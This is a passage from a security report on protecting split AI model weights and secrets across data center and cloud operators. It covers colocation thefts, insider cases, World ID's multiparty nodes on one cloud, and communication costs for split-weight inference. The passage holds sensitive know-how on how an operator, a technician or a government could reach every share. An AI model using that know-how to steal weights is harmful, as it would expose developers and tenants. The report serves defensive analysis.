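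DatacenterDynamics reported that the trick included restarting the server in recovery mode to bypass its security. This attack would probably not have exposed an encrypted share of model weights whose key server withholds the key after an unplanned restart. Rogers offered full compensation, which is far more than many operators' contracts promise. It also called its security protocol "operationally certified", but certification establishes little about whether a technician will follow the protocol on a given evening. Rogers had announced its purchase of the site only days earlier, so tenants may want to check how their operator verifies callers whenever a site is sold.

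This is the clearest documented case of an operator's employee handing over access to a tenant's data. It affected only one tenant, but the thief could have repeated the trick with another company's name, and an employee who hadn't asked for proof the first time might well have failed to ask again.

### Robberies in Chicago and the evidence on insiders

Thieves broke into C I Host's colocation center in Chicago at least four times between August 2005 and October 2007. Goodin (2007), in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)*, confirmed several of the details from police reports. In one raid an intruder held a gun to an employee's head, and in another someone cut a hole through a wall. On October 2, 2007, masked robbers attacked the night manager and left with at least 20 servers.

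Accounts of that last robbery differ. C I Host wrote to its customers that the intruders had cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw. Its chief executive later told a reporter that the intruders had swiped the employee's badge, entered his PIN and forced him to give a fingerprint, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*. If the chief executive was right, the site's three kinds of authentication offered little more protection than one, because a single person could supply all three. A rule requiring two people might have helped, but only one employee was on duty, and the guard from an outside firm wasn't at his post.

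*Insecure Servers* (Miner, 2007) describes how robbers in 2007 took a customer's two expensive servers from a locked cabinet and left cheaper ones in the same rack. The cabinet's keys were in a box that only the manager could open. Another customer, who had lost four servers in 2006, had tied the replacements to the cabinet with metal cable and a padlock, and still had them after the robbery.

The robbers seemed to have inside knowledge, because they cut the wall at one of the few places where nothing blocked the way. Miner reported that the police, the customers and C I Host itself seemed to favor the theory of an inside job. *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007) reports that the company's lawyer also thought the thieves probably knew the layout and the company's operations. But the police had made no arrests months later, so the inside job remains a suspicion.

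Escorting was also weak. When Miner visited with a customer, the guard checked the customer's ID, ignored Miner and left the two of them alone in the server room. A thief who wanted data could have used such a visit to reach the servers without cutting through any walls.

Better-documented insider cases are hard to find. CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026) reports that someone deleted US federal databases held by a hosting company, and that in May 2026 a Virginia jury convicted one of two brothers the company had dismissed. The case concerned computer access, and the article doesn't describe anyone touching a customer's hardware. It is mainly relevant to neoclouds, whose administrators have similar access.

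In 2024, a grand jury indicted a data center's chief executive for allegedly inventing an inspection body that certified his own building at the highest level, in order to win a $10.7 million contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the commission's inspector general (SEC OIG, 2026). In January 2026, prosecutors filed an agreement that postpones the prosecution on certain conditions. Nobody accused him of taking the commission's data. If the allegation is true, a tenant holding a share of split model weights who relied on that certificate would have been relying on the operator's word.

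None of these is a documented case of a colocation technician secretly copying data from even one tenant, let alone two. Other cases may exist, since court papers and news reports often don't make clear who owned the machines and who ran the building.

### Thefts of AI hardware from trucks

Most of the large AI hardware thefts in 2026 happened in transit. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites industry sources and investigators who estimate that over $100 million of data center equipment has been lost in transit since June. In Georgia, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer, and the trailer disappeared with $13 million of equipment. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared in a similar way after someone interfered with its GPS tracker. In Oakland, a truck with the expected company logo collected $11.4 million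 of Nvidia hardware and never delivered it, according to *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* (Bild, 2026).

These thefts are weak evidence about the security of data center cages because the thieves avoided data centers and stole from trucks. Trucks have no badge readers or technicians, and new servers in transit to customers normally hold no weights. The thieves wanted goods to resell, and in one case they stole two trailers with Nvidia logos that contained only sand. Someone trying to steal a weight share needs a particular server, preferably a running one, and gains nothing from a pallet of new chips.

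They do show that organized groups can learn shipping schedules and defeat an escort. A more patient group could use the same information to open a crate, alter a server and let the delivery continue. No reported case fits that description, but anyone holding a share of the weights has good reason to inspect new hardware before loading the share onto it.

### Limits of the public record

Nearly all these cases were discovered because websites went down, servers or bitcoins disappeared, or a certificate expired. Jabber.ru's interceptor might have continued for much longer by renewing one certificate on time. Someone could copy a weight share without causing any of these signs.

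The cases also can't be turned into a rate, since nobody publishes how many cages technicians enter or how many tenants check for theft. Even with a perfect count of cages, undetected copying would remain a problem. Suppose researchers followed 10,000 cages for a year and found no stolen shares. If tenants always noticed such thefts, a standard statistical rule would put the annual risk per cage below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If they noticed only one theft in fifty, the risk could be as high as 1.5% with the same result.

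Operators and hosting companies that know of a theft or seizure have reasons not to disclose it. C I Host's support staff told customers that a router had failed, and the company took several days to admit the robbery. An operator that reports a theft may lose other tenants or face a lawsuit, and telling customers about a secret legal order may be a crime. The Record considered it unlikely that Hetzner and Linode could have acknowledged an order if one existed. If a government had copied two share holders' disks under a secret order, there would be no public case.

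In other ways, the record probably overstates the danger at a large, modern operator. Most of the break-ins and seizures happened more than ten years ago, and C I Host sold cheap space. One of its customers paid $3,800 a year and thought Equinix would charge two to four times as much for better protection. Reporters are also much more likely to cover robberies and FBI raids than years without a breach.

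## Deployed systems that split secrets among independent operators

Companies already split secrets among separate servers, though mostly small secrets such as signing keys. Kaviani and colleagues list Signal, Coinbase, Google, Apple and Meta among the adopters. They also note that many cryptocurrency wallets split a customer's key only between the wallet company and the customer's own device, because setting up other independent holders is difficult. Housing the holders' machines in the same building can also undo the separation.

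### World ID's three nodes

World ID checks that each account belongs to a different person. A device called an Orb photographs a new user's eyes and turns each iris into a string of 12,800 bits, called an iris code. The system compares the new codes with all the stored ones and rejects anyone who has already enrolled. World (formerly Worldcoin), the project behind World ID, splits the codes among three servers, or nodes, so that reading them requires any two nodes to work together.

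World ID's nodes compare iris codes by multiplying long lists of hidden numbers, adding up the products and checking each total against a cutoff. Running a neural network takes much the same arithmetic, so World ID is better evidence about split models than a system that only stores keys.

The security firm Least Authority reviewed the software, and its *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) praises the code and lists only one issue, outdated software components. The review didn't cover the deployment, but the auditors raised concerns about it. All the nodes ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the system, ran two of them, and World hadn't yet chosen an operator for the third. The auditors also read the paper behind the design as indicating that the nodes would have to be colocated to reach practical speed.

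The nominal threshold was two, but the effective threshold was one, whether counted by groups of related organizations or by hosting companies. If AWS rented the building, the landlord's staff could also have physically reached all three servers, but not the software.

Each node also used AWS's key storage service to hold the private key that decrypted the shares users sent it. Someone who had recorded the traffic and obtained two of those keys could have recovered iris codes without access to the servers that compared them. Least Authority judged this storage inadequate and rated World's later changes a partial fix. Encryption between the nodes was optional and off by default when the auditors first looked. World later removed the option, presumably so that encryption is always on.

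The protocol also assumes that every node follows its rules. Least Authority warned that one malicious node could compromise the whole system, so an operator might need to tamper with only one server instead of copying shares from two. The auditors suggested either a protocol that withstands dishonest nodes or hardware that proves which software each node is running. World was considering the hardware, but this would again mean relying on the host not to tamper with the machine, as confidential computing does.

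### New operators on the same cloud

In 2025 World transferred operation of the nodes to outside organizations. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the new operators as the blockchain company Nethermind and three universities: Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in Germany, KAIST in South Korea and UC Berkeley in the US. World Foundation and Tools for Humanity no longer run any nodes, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Neither article explains how four organizations share a three-node design.

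After the change, someone inside World's companies can no longer recover the codes just by combining two of those companies' nodes. The new operators still depend on World for software, so a malicious update could affect several nodes at once. But the code is open source, and World has set up a board to supervise updates.

The machines stayed with the same cloud company. Crowdfund Insider quotes World as saying that each node is an AWS p5.48xlarge, a rented server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and a 3,200-gigabit network connection. The announcement doesn't give a region or a building. The operators' addresses don't show where the servers are, because a university in Germany can manage a rented server in Virginia. Bloomingbit describes KAIST's node as the first in Asia, but that may refer to the university rather than the server.

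The network connection suggests that the servers are close together. It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory and which companies mostly use within a data center. Each node is a single server, so it needs this connection only to reach other machines. But AWS sells the connection together with the chips, so World may have had no choice. The three nodes are most likely in one AWS facility or in neighboring ones and run remotely from different countries, though World hasn't confirmed this.

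In the earlier calculation, the move lowered p, the risk through the holders themselves, but did little to reduce q and r. AWS designed its servers to keep its own staff out of customers' memory, which should make r low for an ordinary engineer. But the company as a whole, or a government with authority over it, would still find all the shares in one place.

A newer network has a similar gap in its public description. TACEO, an Austrian company that helped design World's protocol, runs private computations on what it calls committees of independent nodes. The operators include Nethermind and a Czech university, and the nodes are in the US, Europe and Asia, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation*. A lone technician couldn't reach nodes on three continents, but if the operators all rented from one cloud company, someone with a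 company-wide account there might.

### Why the nodes end up together

In the main test of the protocol they designed for World, Bloemen and colleagues gave each of the three parties one AWS server with eight H100 chips. The servers checked 32 people at a time against a database of 4.2 million iris codes. The system tries 31 rotations of each person's two iris codes in case their head was tilted, so a batch contains 1,984 codes. The servers made 8.3 billion comparisons in 1.94 seconds, or 4.29 billion a second.

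World's announcement gives a rate of only about 50 million comparisons a second, but it may be counting differently. If World counts one person against another as a single comparison, each includes 62 iris-code comparisons, and the rate is about 3.1 billion iris-code comparisons a second, which is closer to the other figure.

The multiplications took only 0.37 of the 1.94 seconds. The rest was spent checking totals against the cutoff, which takes little computing but many messages. *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* (Ha, Hanrot and colleagues, 2026) puts the communication at more than 40 rounds and 81 gigabytes per party for one batch. The estimates below use those figures to show how long the same batch would spend on messages in different places. The delays and link speeds are plausible examples, not measurements of World's system.

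| Where the nodes are | Round-trip delay | 40 rounds | Link speed | Sending 81 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 2 microseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 3,200 gigabits per second | 0.2 seconds |
| Two buildings 20 km apart | 0.2 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds | 200 gigabits per second | 3.2 seconds |
| Germany and California | 150 milliseconds | 6 seconds | 10 gigabits per second | 65 seconds |

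Bloemen and colleagues' own figure of 21 bytes per comparison would give about 175 gigabytes, roughly doubling the values in the last column. With either figure, bandwidth is the main obstacle for World ID. Even between continents, network delay adds much less time than sending the data.

The original system, which World introduced in March 2024, needed far less bandwidth, using 5 gigabits per second across all parties, according to CryptoSlate. It let the nodes see how similar two codes were and did not hide the masks, which mark the parts of an eye covered by lashes or lids. The current version hides both. In Bloemen and colleagues' tests, hiding the masks alone raised the data each party sends for 100,000 cutoff checks from 362 to 2,138 kilobytes. Stronger cryptographic protection therefore increased the pressure to put the machines close together, where one operator can reach them.

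Parties in the same city can pay to avoid sharing an operator. Liu and colleagues propose that each party set up a small data center on the same city block, with its own staff and guards, and connect the centers with fiber. A 150-meter cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500. Sixteen of them would match the 3,200 gigabits per second of World's servers for $8,000 plus network cards, a small sum compared with the price of 24 H100 chips. The parties would still share a government and probably some hardware suppliers.

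Cloud customers can't do this, because they can't run a private cable from an AWS server to one at Microsoft. Liu and colleagues suggest that cloud companies build such paired sites and rent them out, but knew of none that had done so. World ID's apparent concentration at one site is therefore due as much to renting from a cloud as to physical limits.

Liu and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cages for companies that do share an operator, but leave the design to future research. Sensors would detect a break-in and make the server erase its memory, cut its power or destroy itself. This would suit weight shares because the holder could reload the share from an encrypted copy. But the holder would have to switch the sensors off for every repair, so a technician with a forged work order could get past them.

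### Sending less data

Changing the computation is another way to separate the nodes. Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document* describes a planned version of World ID that arranges the codes in a graph, with similar codes linked together. A search moves toward the closest match instead of checking every entry, so the nodes make far fewer comparisons and send much less data. But each step depends on the result of the one before, which adds rounds of communication. The new version could therefore be easier to run with nodes spread across a city, but still be slow with an ocean between them.

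Ha and colleagues split only a decryption key. Ordinary servers hold the whole database in encrypted form and do nearly all the computation on the encrypted codes. The key holders only help decrypt the result, which takes two or three rounds and hundreds of kilobytes per party. An operator could house all the computing servers and learn nothing from them, and the key holders could be on different continents.

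In a test by Ha and colleagues, eight consumer graphics cards compared 32 eyes with 114,688 codes in about 1.8 seconds. They consider this comparable to World's system after accounting for chip prices, but their database was about 37 times smaller. They work for CryptoLab, which makes the encryption software they used. Bloemen and colleagues describe World's design as using network links, which they expect to be within one data center for speed. Ha and colleagues mistakenly criticize it for assuming NVLink, a short-range connection between chips that would require the parties to be in one location.

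This approach doesn't yet transfer to language models, because computing directly on encrypted numbers is still far too slow for them.

### Three clouds in California

Flock, a system by Kaviani and colleagues, spreads shares of a secret over several clouds, and each user's app opens the cloud accounts automatically. In tests on AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, operations took 5% longer on average than in a conventional setup with one server per cloud. Running costs were 0.68 to 2.27 times those of the conventional setup, depending on the task.

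Kaviani and colleagues have good reason to treat the clouds' administrators as separate, since an AWS employee has no account on Google's machines. It is less certain that the servers are in separate buildings, because all three companies also rent space from colocation operators. A customer can pick a region, but the server may be in a leased hall within it, and Flock assumes each cloud is secure without checking where the server is.

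The test setup increased the chance of overlap. All the servers were in California because nearby servers reduce delay, and Kaviani and colleagues describe this as typical for such systems. Nothing suggests that any two servers shared a building, but choosing three clouds for independence and then one state for speed narrows the choice of buildings considerably. If the clouds agreed to issue location certificates that named each building's operator, those certificates would reveal an overlap.

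Flock works well for small secrets. Retrieving a split key took about a third of a second, and signing a message with one took 1.4 seconds. Decrypting 128 bytes without letting any server see the key took 22 seconds, although the servers could do part of that work in advance.

Flock requires the secret inputs to each computation to belong to one user. A model served to the public doesn't fit this rule because it combines the developer's weights with a customer's prompt. The developer could set up the cloud accounts itself, and controlling all the accounts wouldn't reveal anything new to it because it already knows the weights. However, a thief who stole the developer's cloud logins could then collect every share without entering a building.

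### Networks that count the data center

Some blockchain networks treat the data center as a separate risk from the machine's owner. The Internet Computer, which runs applications on machines owned by many companies, splits each signing key among the machines in a group called a subnet. Its token holders vote on the makeup of subnets. As of 2024, a standard 13-machine subnet could include at most one machine from any machine owner, one from any data center, one from any data center owner and two from any country.

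The limit on data center owners is the most useful part for weight shares. A limit per building would allow two machines in different Digital Realty data centers, and someone with a company-wide account might be able to reach both. A 13-machine subnet can withstand four dishonest machines, so an attacker working through data centers has to compromise at least five owners. An attacker working through governments would need at least three countries, because the rules don't allow five machines in two countries. The owner limit depends on accurate records, though, and it could miss an operator that rents from another, as Equinix does from Digital Realty.

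The Internet Computer can spread its machines out because they need only a few rounds of messages to agree on each block of transactions. It splits only the keys, and every machine in a subnet keeps a full copy of the applications' data. Spreading the machines over 13 buildings therefore protects the network's decisions but gives someone who wants to read the data 13 places to try. Someone placing weight shares would want to use the network's placement rules without storing a full copy of the weights on every machine.

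Solana, another blockchain, uses an incentive to spread its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, across data centers. The Solana Foundation lends its own tokens to validators, and its criteria have excluded those in data centers with too large a percentage of the network's stake. Validators can still use such a data center if they do without the loan. The program is meant to keep the network running and doesn't protect any split secret.

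In November 2022 the German company Hetzner cut off the Solana validators on its servers. The validators had many different owners, but because they shared a host, about a fifth of the network's stake went offline at once. Both networks revise their rules, so the current limits may differ from those given here.

### Language models on split weights

Distance between operators affects a language model differently than it affects World ID. World ID can make billions of comparisons in parallel, so it needs few rounds of communication for a huge amount of work. A language model has to finish each layer before starting the next, and it has to generate its tokens in order.

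Bloemen and colleagues' method for finding the sign of a hidden number takes one round fewer than the number has bits, or 63 rounds for 64-bit shares. If a model had 32 layers and needed only one such step in each, which is fewer than real models need, each token would take 32 × 63 = 2,016 rounds. With the delays in the table above, each token would spend 4 milliseconds waiting in one room, 0.4 seconds across a city and about five minutes between Germany and California.

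A designer can cut the number of rounds by sending more data. A different circuit for the same step needs about seven rounds for 64 bits, which would reduce the wait between continents to around 34 seconds per token. Bloemen and colleagues chose to use more rounds and send less data. A protocol tuned this way for one building can work poorly if the holders later move apart.

Lower delay also explains why Liu and colleagues' system ran ten times faster when they used a direct cable. Their first version for the cable was about four times slower than the original program on an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, because they had written it to move large amounts of data. The final version sent each small message immediately and used only about 5 of the cable's 200 gigabits per second. In what they call an optimistic estimate, moving from long-distance links to a fast local network could eventually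 make such systems up to a thousand times faster.

Published speeds for large models are very low, even over local links. SIGMA, a two-party system from 2024 that protects both the model and the prompt, took 44 seconds to run a single pass of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, with a trusted dealer preparing some of the work in advance. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a local network was up to ten times faster than a long-distance one. If SIGMA slowed down tenfold, a pass between distant cities would take about seven minutes.

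As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to serve a frontier model from weight shares held by separate hosts. SIGMA took 44 seconds per pass on a model far smaller than today's leading ones, and a service that produces 50 tokens a second would be about 2,200 times faster. This report's figures for one operator's access to split model weights therefore describe a possible system, and the first real one would have strong reasons to use a single building.

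Developers can already split the key to an encrypted copy of the weights among operators, so that someone who stole the copy would need shares from several of them to read it. A 32-byte key is small enough that its holders can be on different continents, and Flock's results suggest that retrieving it would take well under a second if the holders were nearby. To run the model, however, the developer has to reassemble the key on machines that hold all the weights, and anyone who can compromise those machines can get the weights without the other holders' shares.
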